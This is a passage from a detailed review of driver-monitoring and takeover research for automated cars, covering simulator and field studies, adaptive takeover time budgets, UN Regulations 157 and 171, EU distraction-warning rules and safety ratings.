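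In this design, a reminder could arrive just before the automation failed and act as a warning. The test-track experiment avoids this problem. Vasquez (2015), in *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers’ Trust*, analysed data from 56 people who had driven a Level 2 prototype in a project for NHTSA. In three one-hour sessions, they did email, web and navigation tasks on a tablet. The car prompted 18 of them after 2 seconds of inattention and 21 after 7 seconds, and never prompted the other 17. In one session, the experimenter made the car drift out of its lane with no alert and with the attention prompts off, so any benefit had to come from how the drivers were already behaving.

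| When the car prompted the driver | Looked up during the drift | Took the wheel | Car left its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 seconds of inattention | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| After 2 seconds of inattention | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Never | 41% | 35% | 100% |

Only the difference in looking up was statistically significant. Of the drivers prompted after 7 seconds, 80% looked up, about twice the 41% among those without prompts. Vasquez's abstract describes the prompted drivers as five times more likely to react, but that figure compares odds (80 to 20 against 41 to 59, a ratio of 5.7). The ratio is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 24.6.

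Drivers who looked up rarely kept the car in its lane, probably because it left the lane within about 3 seconds. The experiment recorded whether drivers reacted but not how quickly, so it doesn't show how much time the prompts saved. The results suggest that prompts can get more drivers to notice a silent failure without giving them enough time to correct it.

The stricter prompts had surprisingly little effect. Drivers in the 2-second group received an average of 223 prompts an hour, compared with 64 in the 7-second group. About 44% of all prompts were false, meaning that the driver had been watching the road. By the time of the silent drift, the 2-second group had received an average of 76 prompts, 36 of them false, and the 7-second group had received 20, 8 of them false. Drivers may have learned to ignore the prompts because so many were false, or come to rely on them as a cue to look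 at the road.

Lower trust in the automation doesn't explain the benefit of the 7-second prompts. Both prompted groups trusted the car less than the unprompted drivers did (5.3 and 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3), but only one of them was more likely to look up. These effects may change with longer use, since IIHS, a US road-safety institute, found that over a month drivers learned to fit other activities around a car's alerts.

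### Is it the monitoring or the alert?

Both experiments compared drivers who got attention alerts with drivers who got none, so they don't show whether measuring attention was necessary. A chime on a timer might have kept drivers just as alert without a camera.

Testing whether measuring attention speeds up responses would require another group that receives the same messages, equally often, at times copied from someone else's drive. The timing of their alerts would then be unrelated to where they were looking. If drivers with attention-based alerts still responded faster, the difference could be attributed to the measurement. Neither Gaspar and colleagues nor Vasquez had such a group. Vasquez compared two settings of the same monitoring system, but they differed in the number of prompts and of false alarms as well as in the threshold.

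Much of any gain in takeover speed may well come from the alert itself. Safe-D, a US university programme on transport safety, reported that drivers reacted substantially faster to an automation failure after a cue of any type or complexity than without one. The cues were meant for moments when the car predicts that its automation is likely to fail, and that prediction requires no information about the driver's eyes. *A novel driver monitoring and feedback system improves takeover performance in conditional automated driving* claims a benefit at Level 3 in its title, but crediting the monitoring for it would require a comparison with alerts given without monitoring.

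*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also tested takeover requests without monitoring attention. In a simulator, 18 people supervised at least 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before a beep signalled that they should take over because a stationary vehicle was blocking the road ahead. In some trials, the experimenter also released a peppermint scent, either when the beep sounded or 3 seconds before it.

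| Signal | Mean takeover time | Takeovers timed | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.78 s | 9 | 6 of 12 |
| Beep and scent cued together | 3.18 s | 11 | 7 of 13 |
| Scent cued 3 s before the beep | 2.12 s | 6 | 3 of 8 |

The early scent appears to save 1.7 seconds, but there are several reasons to doubt this. Timing started at the beep, so any driver who noticed the scent first had a head start. Measured from the scent, takeovers in this group took 5.1 seconds. However, most of the group may not have had a head start, since only two of eight drivers recalled smelling the early scent, compared with eight of 13 when the scent and beep came together. The experimenter also operated the sprayer by hand, and people in a pilot test did not notice the smell until about 3 seconds after the spray.

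Technical faults also left only 33 of the 54 planned trials usable, and each signal was tested with a different version of the driving scenario. Wang and colleagues present the results as exploratory and don't claim that the early scent caused the faster responses. The collision rates show that the test was severe and that none of the three signals made it safe.

### Making attention a condition

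A car could wait for inattentive drivers to look before it does anything difficult, instead of interrupting them. At a roundabout, for example, a Level 2 car would stop at the line and enter only once the driver had checked for traffic. The driver should then be watching the right place when the automation is most likely to make a mistake.

Illgner, Miličić and Baumann tested this in *Shift the gaze* with 124 BMW employees in a moving simulator. One version of the car entered roundabouts and junctions after the driver pressed the accelerator or a button. The other entered once the driver had looked in the required directions and the way was clear. An experimenter following a fixed protocol decided when the second version should go, so the results show how people behave with such a system but not whether a camera could run it reliably.

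Illgner and colleagues had eye-tracking data from 54 of the drivers. Among drivers who wanted the car to go, the share looking along its planned path rose by about 6.5 percentage points a second as it was about to proceed. At one roundabout, the car set off although another vehicle had priority, and the share fell at about the same rate. A car might use this difference to detect whether its driver agrees with what it is about to do. But all the data on drivers who disagreed come from that one roundabout, so the pattern could partly reflect where the other vehicle was.

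The experiment can't show whether waiting for the driver's gaze leads to faster interventions, because it measured how often drivers braked, not how quickly they took over, and every driver intervened in every failure with both versions. With the gaze-based version, drivers braked in 25% of potentially hazardous situations, such as when a pedestrian stood beside a crossing, if braking left the automation on, and in 13% if braking switched it off. That difference comes from what the brake pedal does, so achieving it would not require reading the driver's attention.

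### Letting the person drive and the automation help

A more radical option is to have the person drive and the automation step in only when the person is distracted. Drivers then have to watch the road because they are steering, which largely removes the supervision problem.

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) compared this "backup" arrangement with supervised automation and ordinary driving. The participants were 91 students using a desktop simulator. They all did a visual memory task on a separate laptop during a drive of under three minutes, in which a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle blocked the road. The supervised automation was programmed to drive straight into both.

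Drivers looked away 75% of the time when supervising the automation, 54% with backup and 53% when driving manually. When supervising, they failed to respond to 31% of the hazards. With backup, drivers hit a hazard without noticing it or trying to avoid it in only 3% of encounters.

These two percentages are not really comparable. For supervised drives, the researchers looked for steering or braking in the recorded data, while for backup drives they relied on the experimenter's impression of whether the driver had noticed the hazard. In the same study, backup drivers hit the hazards in 45 of 102 encounters, while manual drivers had no collisions in 24 encounters. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the automation, and another 18 involved software malfunctions.

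The rule for returning control helps explain this. The automation was supposed to take over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds and hand back control after the driver had watched the road for 2 seconds, but a programming error doubled these times to 3 and 4 seconds. At the planned speed, drivers had about 5 seconds to respond to the tree and about 2 to respond to the motorcycle. A driver who looked up just as the tree appeared could spend 4 of those 5 seconds waiting to be allowed to steer. Acting on attention readings can therefore slow a takeover if the car keeps control until the driver has watched the road for a set time, even when the driver is already turning the wheel.

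The experiment had more encouraging results on unnecessary interventions. When any long glance away triggered the backup, the automation was in control for 56% of the drive. This fell to 17% when the backup also had to detect that the car was about to leave the road or hit something, with no clear increase in the time spent off the road. Among drivers supervising automation, keeping a hand on the wheel cut missed hazards from 12 of 26 to 4 of 26, even though drivers with a hand on the wheel looked away about as much as the others.

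### Asking distracted drivers earlier

Sending the takeover request earlier gives drivers who respond slowly more time, and the car can use attention readings to identify those drivers. This requires the car to predict the takeover, so it suits roadworks marked on a map but not a failure that the automation hasn't detected.

Gaspar and colleagues tested this on the third group in their Iowa experiment. Every driver received a takeover request 7 seconds before the car reached roadworks. Distracted drivers in this group also got a "Look Forward" message 3 seconds before the request, which gave them 10 seconds in all. They tended to return their hands to the wheel earlier than drivers without the extra message, but the difference was not statistically significant, and steering times were almost the same.

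When the automation failed in a curve, the early message again seemed to bring drivers' hands back to the wheel sooner, but the evidence that it affected steering was less clear. This test was also unrealistic, because the experimenters knew when the failure would happen and could send a message 3 seconds before it. A car that could foresee such a failure would send the takeover request earlier instead.

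No driver hit the roadworks with or without the additional message, so 7 seconds was evidently enough. Many drivers took over before the request, perhaps because they could see the roadworks coming. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that once drivers have had enough time, looking up earlier may not help further. An earlier request could still help in a harder situation, or for drivers slower than these eight. It would also be useful if drivers spent the extra time checking their mirrors instead of steering sooner, but steering times alone can't show whether they did.

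### Adaptive time budgets

Researchers at Delft have developed this idea into a rule that gives each driver a time budget to suit how long they are likely to need. In Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the calculation has three steps:

1. Predict the driver's takeover time from the driver's state and the traffic.
2. Add a buffer, which is time to complete the manoeuvre after the first control action.
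3. Send the request that far ahead of the point where the automation can no longer cope.

To choose the buffer, they reused the simulator experiment from Delft's work on predicting takeover times, with its fixed budget of 7 seconds. After every takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Those who had taken over within 3 seconds typically wanted a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30. The rule is therefore:

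- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, time budget = prediction + 6.35 s.
- If it is more than 3 seconds, time budget = prediction + 5.30 s.

At 100 km/h, a driver predicted to need 2 seconds would get the request 8.35 seconds, or 232 metres, before the obstacle. One predicted to need 4 seconds would get it 9.30 seconds, or 258 metres, before. Oddly, the warning time drops in the middle of the range, from 9.35 seconds for a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds to 8.40 for one predicted to need 3.1. Liang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the drivers' preferences that would avoid this drop by setting the warning time at 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time.

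Liang and colleagues also report that drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds performed best. But every driver had the same 7 seconds, so the buffer was simply 7 minus the takeover time, and a driver with a 5-second buffer was one who took over in 2 seconds. The result may mean only that quick drivers, or drivers in easy traffic, did well. To show that the buffer itself matters, the researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. They cite another experiment in which 4 seconds was the most popular of the margins offered to drivers, which were 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds.

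Liang and colleagues calculated how closely their rule would have matched the time budgets that drivers in the Delft experiment said they wanted, and found an average error 13% smaller than with a fixed 7 seconds. No driver in the experiment used an adaptive budget. Since most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have done about as well as the rule. Mercedes-Benz already gives drivers 10 seconds. The rule would need to beat a well-chosen fixed budget to show that its prediction helps.

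An adaptive time budget also doesn't help in an emergency. In the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) restricts the method to takeovers the car can foresee, such as at the end of a motorway section, before roadworks or in severe weather. If the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes or something enters the lane, there is no spare time to allocate, and Liang leaves these cases to automatic manoeuvres.

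### How much time could a prediction save?

A fixed time budget has to be long enough for nearly everyone, so most drivers get more time than they need. A good prediction of how long each driver needs would reduce this extra time. The size of the reduction depends on how much uncertainty remains after the prediction.

In an illustrative example, takeover times average 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.5. If they follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, then 99% of them are shorter than the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations:

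4 + 2.33 × 2.5 ≈ 9.8 seconds

Now suppose the car can predict each driver's takeover time, and the actual times vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of only 1.5 seconds. For a driver predicted to need 4 seconds, the calculation becomes:

4 + 2.33 × 1.5 ≈ 7.5 seconds

The request can come 2.3 seconds later with the same 1% risk that the driver has not acted in time. At 120 km/h, the car would then need to detect the problem 250 metres ahead instead of 327. Only quick drivers would get a later request. A driver predicted to need 7 seconds should have 10.5, which is more than the fixed budget, so slow drivers would be safer with an earlier request.

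This example assumes a very good predictor. Cutting the standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds means explaining 64% of the variance in takeover times, while the models tested at Delft and Leeds explained about 13% and 44%. The table shows what models with that accuracy would achieve in this example. The last column uses a log-normal distribution instead of a normal one, with the same mean and standard deviation but a long tail of slow responses.

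| Variance explained by the prediction | Remaining standard deviation | Budget for 99%, normal | Budget for 99%, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 s | 9.8 s | 12.9 s |
| 13% | 2.3 s | 9.4 s | 12.2 s |
| 44% | 1.9 s | 8.4 s | 10.2 s |
| 64% | 1.5 s | 7.5 s | 8.7 s |

The normal distribution is clearly wrong for takeover times. With a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, it implies that more than 5% of drivers respond before the request. Real times are right-skewed, so covering 99% of drivers requires a longer time budget than the simple formula gives. In the log-normal version of the example, about 3% of drivers would miss a budget of 9.8 seconds, instead of the intended 1%.

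The log-normal curve is only a convenient approximation, and very slow takeovers could be more common than it predicts. Takeover times also tend to vary more when their average is longer, so adding the same margin for everyone would probably give the slowest drivers too little extra time.

All the budgets in the table end at the first control action, so they include no time for the manoeuvre. The Delft buffer must cover both the manoeuvre and any error in the prediction. If a driver is predicted to need 4 seconds, the Delft rule allows 9.3 seconds. With the very good predictor and normally distributed times, one driver in a hundred would still take at least 7.5 seconds to act, leaving at most 1.8 seconds to brake or change lanes.

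Changing the budget also changes the behaviour the car has to predict, because people given more time usually take longer to respond. A model trained on drivers with 7 seconds would probably underestimate how long they take when they have 10. The car would need a model trained on a range of budgets, but everyone in the Delft data had the same budget.

### Guiding the eyes after the request

After a takeover request sounds, the car can show the driver where to look. Drivers often start to steer before checking their mirrors, and a signal at the mirror might get them to look there first.

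The AAA Foundation tested visual guidance during takeovers with 12 people in a simulator. When another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot, a red box appeared around the side mirror for 4 seconds. The box flashed five times a second in one version and stayed steady in the other. Every participant used both versions and also took over without guidance. They were less likely to collide with a second hazard when they had the flashing box.

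This result is promising because it concerns the quality of the takeover as well as its speed. A driver who pauses to check a mirror may steer later and still be safer. But with only 12 drivers, a few more or fewer collisions could change the result. The experiment also had no condition in which something flashed somewhere other than the mirror, so the flashing may have helped by making drivers more cautious in general.

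The other vehicle triggered the box, which would have appeared even if the driver was already looking in the mirror. The experiment therefore supports giving drivers information about hazards, but it did not test whether measuring their attention helps. A system that used gaze could highlight only the mirrors the driver had not yet checked. That might prevent some unnecessary flashing, but if the eye tracker wrongly registered a glance at the mirror, the driver would miss a warning that the simpler system would have given.

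## When should a car warn, hand over or stop?

Whether a car should warn its driver, hand over control or stop by itself depends on what the driver is doing and how well the automation can keep driving without them.

If the driver is attentive, a clear, timely request to take over may be enough. The car should also release control as soon as the driver acts. In the backup-control experiment, some drivers crashed while trying to steer because the automation was still controlling the steering.

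A driver who is reading messages but would react to a chime needs a warning first. At Level 2 the warning should come even when no takeover is due, because the automation can fail at any moment without alerting the driver. At Level 3 the driver may keep reading, and the car only has to make sure it can still get their attention.

A driver who doesn't react to anything may be asleep or ill. The car then has nobody to hand over to, so it has to slow down and stop by itself.

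A camera often can't distinguish an unresponsive driver from an absorbed one, so cars test for a response with escalating warnings. They show a message, add a sound, perhaps brake sharply for a moment, and treat a driver who ignores all of this as unresponsive. Each step takes a few seconds, and the automation has to keep driving in the meantime.

### Why handing over can be the worse choice

If the automation switches off while the driver is looking at a phone, nobody is driving for a moment. Handing over makes sense only if the driver, in their current state, is less likely to crash than the automation would be while stopping the car.

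The right choice depends partly on why the automation needs help. If the car is nearing the end of a motorway section and every sensor is working, the automation can safely steer for another 20 seconds, so there is little reason to force a handover on a driver who hasn't looked up. If the forward camera has failed, the automation may have very little information about the road ahead, and handing over even to a startled driver could be the better choice.

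Slowing down also gives the driver more time. Suppose a car at 120 km/h detects a blocked lane 300 metres ahead. At constant speed, it reaches the blockage in 9 seconds. If it brakes at 1 m/s² from the moment it requests a takeover, it arrives after 10.7 seconds at 81 km/h, with less than half its original kinetic energy. Braking at 2 m/s², which is still fairly gentle, gives the driver almost 17 seconds to take over. If they don't, the car stops after 278 metres, before it reaches the blockage.

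A car that stops in a motorway lane could be hit from behind, so stopping whenever the camera loses sight of the driver's eyes would be a bad policy.

### Level 3: UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve new models.

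The car must make a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also keep checking that the driver is "available", which requires at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberately moving the head or body, or using a control that only the driver can reach. If it doesn't detect two signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must make a takeover request.

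A driver engrossed in a film would pass this test, because they still blink and shift in the seat. This is intentional, since a Level 3 driver may look away from the road. But the test measures something closer to alertness than attention, and it does not measure readiness to take over.

During a takeover request, the automation keeps driving and may slow down. The car must switch off any film or game on its own screens, though it can't do the same to a phone in the driver's hand. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began before doing so, unless the car or the automation has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver.

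The regulation also lets a driver end the automation by taking hold of the wheel during a takeover request, but only if the car confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. A driver who actively steers, or who brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, can take over more directly. This seems a sensible compromise, since it makes a reflexive grab by a driver who hasn't looked up less likely to end the automation but doesn't lock out someone who is already avoiding a hazard.

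In the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It must aim for the safest stopping place it can reach. A car that can change lanes by itself may get to the hard shoulder, while others stop in their own lane. The driver can take over at any time until the car stops.

The stages add up to a long time. If a driver falls asleep just after giving the last signs of being awake, a car that uses the full time allowed would:

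- warn the driver after 30 seconds;
- make a takeover request after 45 seconds;
- make it more insistent by 49 seconds;
- begin to stop after 55 seconds at the earliest.

At 120 km/h, the car covers about 1.8 kilometres in those 55 seconds. Carmakers may set shorter intervals. The delay matters less than it would at Level 2, because the automation is supposed to handle every situation it encounters, but it is dangerous if the driver's help is needed during that time.

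For events that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. At speed *v*, with a 10-second request and braking at 4 m/s², the distance is

10*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4)

At 120 km/h this comes to 333 + 139 = 472 metres. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling off a lorry, the car has to request a takeover as soon as it detects the hazard, however close the hazard is.

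### Is ten seconds enough?

A British government study raised doubts about the 10-second takeover period. According to the Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025), 97 people used simulators in London and Loughborough. They did tasks such as a wordsearch, eating popcorn or using a phone until the car asked them to take over because of roadworks or congestion. Some needed more than 10 seconds to do so. Phone users were faster than others, but often kept using the phone while driving manually. Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request.

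Taking more than 10 seconds isn't necessarily dangerous, because a Level 3 car then starts to slow down rather than switching off, and the driver can still take over. Some slow participants were also being careful. The missing mirror checks are more worrying. Some of the highly distracted drivers in the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues needed more than 10 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, so a longer period might help some people, but it wouldn't help those who never think of looking.

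More recent changes to Regulation 157 have mainly concerned matters other than driver monitoring. *UN R157* (2025), from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, describes a supplement that allows automatic lane changes only on roads where the car can judge and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September 2026 a UN working group supported a proposal on how carmakers manage safety. A bigger change came in June 2026, when UN members adopted a separate regulation for automated driving systems in general, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

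### Level 2: UN Regulation 171

At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time, so the car must act much sooner when they look away. The original version of the rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the car can't determine gaze, it may use head direction instead. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away.

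The table gives the latest times at which a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must act if the driver looks away and does not look back. Carmakers may act sooner or skip a stage.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 s | Repeat this more strongly, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
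| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 s | Begin an automatic safe stop | 600 m |

The sequence for hands off the wheel is slower. In the original version, the car has 5 seconds to ask the driver to hold the wheel, or 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must add sound or vibration 10 seconds later, and begin to stop within another 10 seconds.

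The instruction at 13 seconds looks odd, because it tells someone who hasn't watched the road for 13 seconds to take control at once. If they obey without looking, the result could be worse than if the car had kept steering and slowed down. The car doesn't switch off, though, and it must start to stop if the driver fails to respond. The drafters suggest keeping the steering on while the driver's hands are off the wheel in a related case, where the driver has accelerated past the speed at which the system may assist.

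A driver can count as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, so someone typing a message could repeatedly restart the 5-second count. Carmakers must address this, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation does not specify a method. They must also lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip after prolonged inattention, at the latest once the system has had to begin a second safe stop.

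The drafters acknowledge that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

### More automation, same driver

The 2025 and 2026 amendments let Level 2 cars do more. The 2025 set allows hands-off driving on motorways, and lets the car start a lane change there on its own if the driver's hands are on the wheel. UN members adopted this set in March 2025, and it was due to take effect that September, according to *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), a summary from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT. The car should still stop if the driver ignores requests to look at the road.

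The second set, adopted in June 2026, goes further by letting cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a critical article from a European road-safety group. Cars may do this hands-free on motorways, and with the driver's hands on the wheel on all other roads, including in cities. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists stronger monitoring of inattention among the changes.

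At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the changes provided none, and replied that each new version adds uses for the systems and is not meant to correct safety problems. China's question seems the right one. Norway had reservations about bringing Level 2 so close to full automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*.

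Another proposal would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between opposing traffic, and no junctions or crossings at the same level. The working group sent the proposal to a vote in November 2026.

ETSC argues that a driver whose eyes are on the road isn't necessarily ready to take over. The test-track crashes reported by Victor and colleagues support this. But those drivers were also getting reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, so a hands-on rule would not have solved the problem either. The backup-control study is more favourable to hands-on rules, because supervising drivers who held the wheel missed fewer hazards. That result comes from a small simulator experiment, so it is weak evidence for a rule that will affect millions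 of cars, but it is a reason to study the question before allowing hands-off driving on more roads.

### The EU rule for all new cars

Since 7 July 2026, the EU has also required all new cars and vans to warn distracted drivers during ordinary driving, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The details are in the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023).

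At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Both limits can be 1.5 seconds longer when conditions are difficult for the camera. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it may get stronger until the driver looks up.

Only off-road glances into a defined zone can trigger a mandatory warning. The zone starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the side. It includes the driver's lap and usually the gear lever. A driver who holds a phone up against the windscreen, or turns to face a passenger, can look for any length of time without triggering a mandatory warning. Carmakers may add warnings for other behaviour.

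Drivers can switch the warnings off, but they come back on each time the car starts. The car may also suspend the warning system while a Level 2 or Level 3 feature with suitable monitoring of its own is active. Switching on Level 2 can therefore lengthen the permitted downward glance from 3.5 to 5 seconds. This is reasonable if the automation would handle most of what happens in the extra 1.5 seconds, but harder to justify if the main worry is that the automation will fail without alerting the driver.

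The data-protection rules forbid the system from identifying the driver from their face or other bodily features. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and must process that data in a closed loop. A carmaker that wanted to use the same camera images for anything else would need a separate legal basis under EU data-protection law.

The approval test is less demanding than the rule. The authority can use a single test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask, beard or moustache. The driver looks at points such as each knee, the glove box and the centre screen. Passing the test proves little about how well the camera works on the faces that are hardest to read, although the carmaker must also document how the system performs in less favourable conditions.

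Countries outside the EU can adopt much the same rule. In March 2026, UN members approved a regulation based on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

### What the safety ratings add

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, sets stricter limits than the law. It expects a warning when the driver looks away from the road for 3 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The total resets only when the driver looks back at the road for at least 2 seconds.

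The second limit catches drivers who text in short glances, whom the EU rule misses. If they repeatedly look down for 1.2 seconds and up for 0.5, their total time looking down reaches 10 seconds after about 14 seconds. A driver who tunes the radio with one-second glances and looks at the road for 2 seconds after each would get no warning under either rule.

Carmakers can ignore these limits, but they now lose more Euro NCAP points if they do. Drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth 2 points, and driver monitoring is worth 25 from 2026, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*.

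In the United States, IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its criteria require a system to watch the driver's eyes and hands, and to escalate quickly through different kinds of alert. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to slow the car and remain unavailable for the rest of the trip. Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Carmakers have changed many of these systems since, so the grades are an unreliable guide to what is on sale now.

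### Where the limits come from

Strong evidence shows that looking away is dangerous. A preparatory study for the European Commission cites research that found visual distraction, such as looking at a phone while texting, to be the most dangerous kind. In the American 100-car study, which filmed ordinary drivers for about a year, looking away for a total of more than 2 seconds in a 6-second period roughly doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

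But none of this shows that the limit should be exactly 3, 3.5 or 5 seconds. The risk presumably rises steadily the longer someone looks away from the road, so any limit is a compromise.

In manual driving, looking away for an extra second or two can cause a crash, so a 3.5-second limit doesn't mean that 3.4 seconds is safe. In one example, two cars are travelling at 120 km/h, 2 seconds or 67 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 5 m/s² just as the driver behind looks down. If that driver looks up after 2 seconds, takes another second to react and brakes at 8 m/s², the car stops about 8 metres short of the one in front. If the driver looks up only when the warning sounds at 3.5 seconds, and reacts and brakes the same way, the cars collide. Automatic emergency braking might prevent this, and at Level 2 the automation should already be slowing the car.

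A stricter limit produces more warnings, many of them during glances that would have ended harmlessly. In the test-track experiment analysed by Vasquez, prompts after 2 seconds came more than three times as often as prompts after 7, but drivers responded no better when the car drifted. If drivers can turn the system off, annoyance may lead them to do so, which can cancel out the benefit. If, for example, 90% of drivers leave a lenient system on and only 60% leave a strict one on, the strict system must help each user 1.5 times as much to provide the same total benefit.

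The EU requires carmakers to keep false alarms to a minimum. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) adds a drive on real roads, after which the organisation can withhold or withdraw points if a feature is seriously unpopular with drivers. This gives carmakers a reason to avoid false alarms as well as missed warnings, though deciding what counts as "serious" takes a lot of judgement.

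Varying the limit with the traffic, much as AttenD2.0 does, may be a better way to resolve the trade-off. The EU rule lets carmakers adapt warnings to road conditions within its maximum times, so they can set a stricter limit in traffic but can't exceed the maximum on an empty road.

### The United States

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. A carmaker can sell a Level 2 system there without proving that it detects a distracted driver within a set time, and IIHS's ratings are voluntary.

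American regulators have more power after a crash. ETSC says that carmakers in the United States must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order recalls, while the EU has no central agency that does this. Regulation 171 does require carmakers to report serious incidents to the authorities that approved their cars. The United States is therefore better placed to find out that a monitoring system isn't working once it is in use, although Europe does more to check the system before it is sold.

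In 2026, NHTSA was still planning basic research, including a study in which 48 drivers would use a monitor that tracks the traffic scene as well as the driver. The study could test whether tracking traffic reduces unnecessary warnings without missing dangerous glances. The researchers would need to compare this monitor with one that tracks only the driver, on the same roads and with the same kind of alert. With two groups of 24 drivers, they could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations. They could detect smaller differences if every driver used both monitors, but 48 people are far too few to measure an effect on crashes.

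## Do attention alerts keep drivers ready on real roads?

On real roads, attention alerts usually get drivers to make the required response, such as moving the wheel or glancing up, but it is much less certain that this keeps them ready to take over. The best field evidence comes from two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which volunteers borrowed a car for about a month while cameras recorded them. Neither study timed takeovers, so the results provide only indirect evidence of how ready the drivers were.

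### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) analysed the driving of 14 people who each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used Level 2 automation before. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, a message on the central screen asked the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The car then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

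The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. In 98% of cases, the driver responded before the alert went beyond the first message, which stayed on screen for about 3 seconds on average. The table shows how this changed with experience.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first message, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
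| Average length of the first message | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

By the fourth week, drivers got an alert roughly every three miles but rarely let one escalate. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how soon they had to respond to an alert.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond to alerts faster. The first messages did get shorter, but drivers who had both hands off the wheel took as long to put one back in the fourth week as in the first. The improvement may have come from the other alerts, about half of the total, in which the driver already had a hand on the wheel and only had to move it enough for the sensor to register. Learning to do that sooner has little to do with being ready to take over.

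Drivers also did other things between alerts. From 10 seconds before a first message until 10 seconds after it, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on non-driving tasks. After an alert ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in week 1.

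These figures cover only the moments around alerts, so they don't show whether drivers were more distracted over whole trips. There was also no usable gaze data for about a third of the first messages, because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems.

The alerts drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first message, 56% while it was on the screen and 74% afterwards. They spent most of the difference looking at the central screen, where the message appeared. An alert could therefore make a driver who had been watching the traffic with a hand resting on the wheel less ready for a few seconds.

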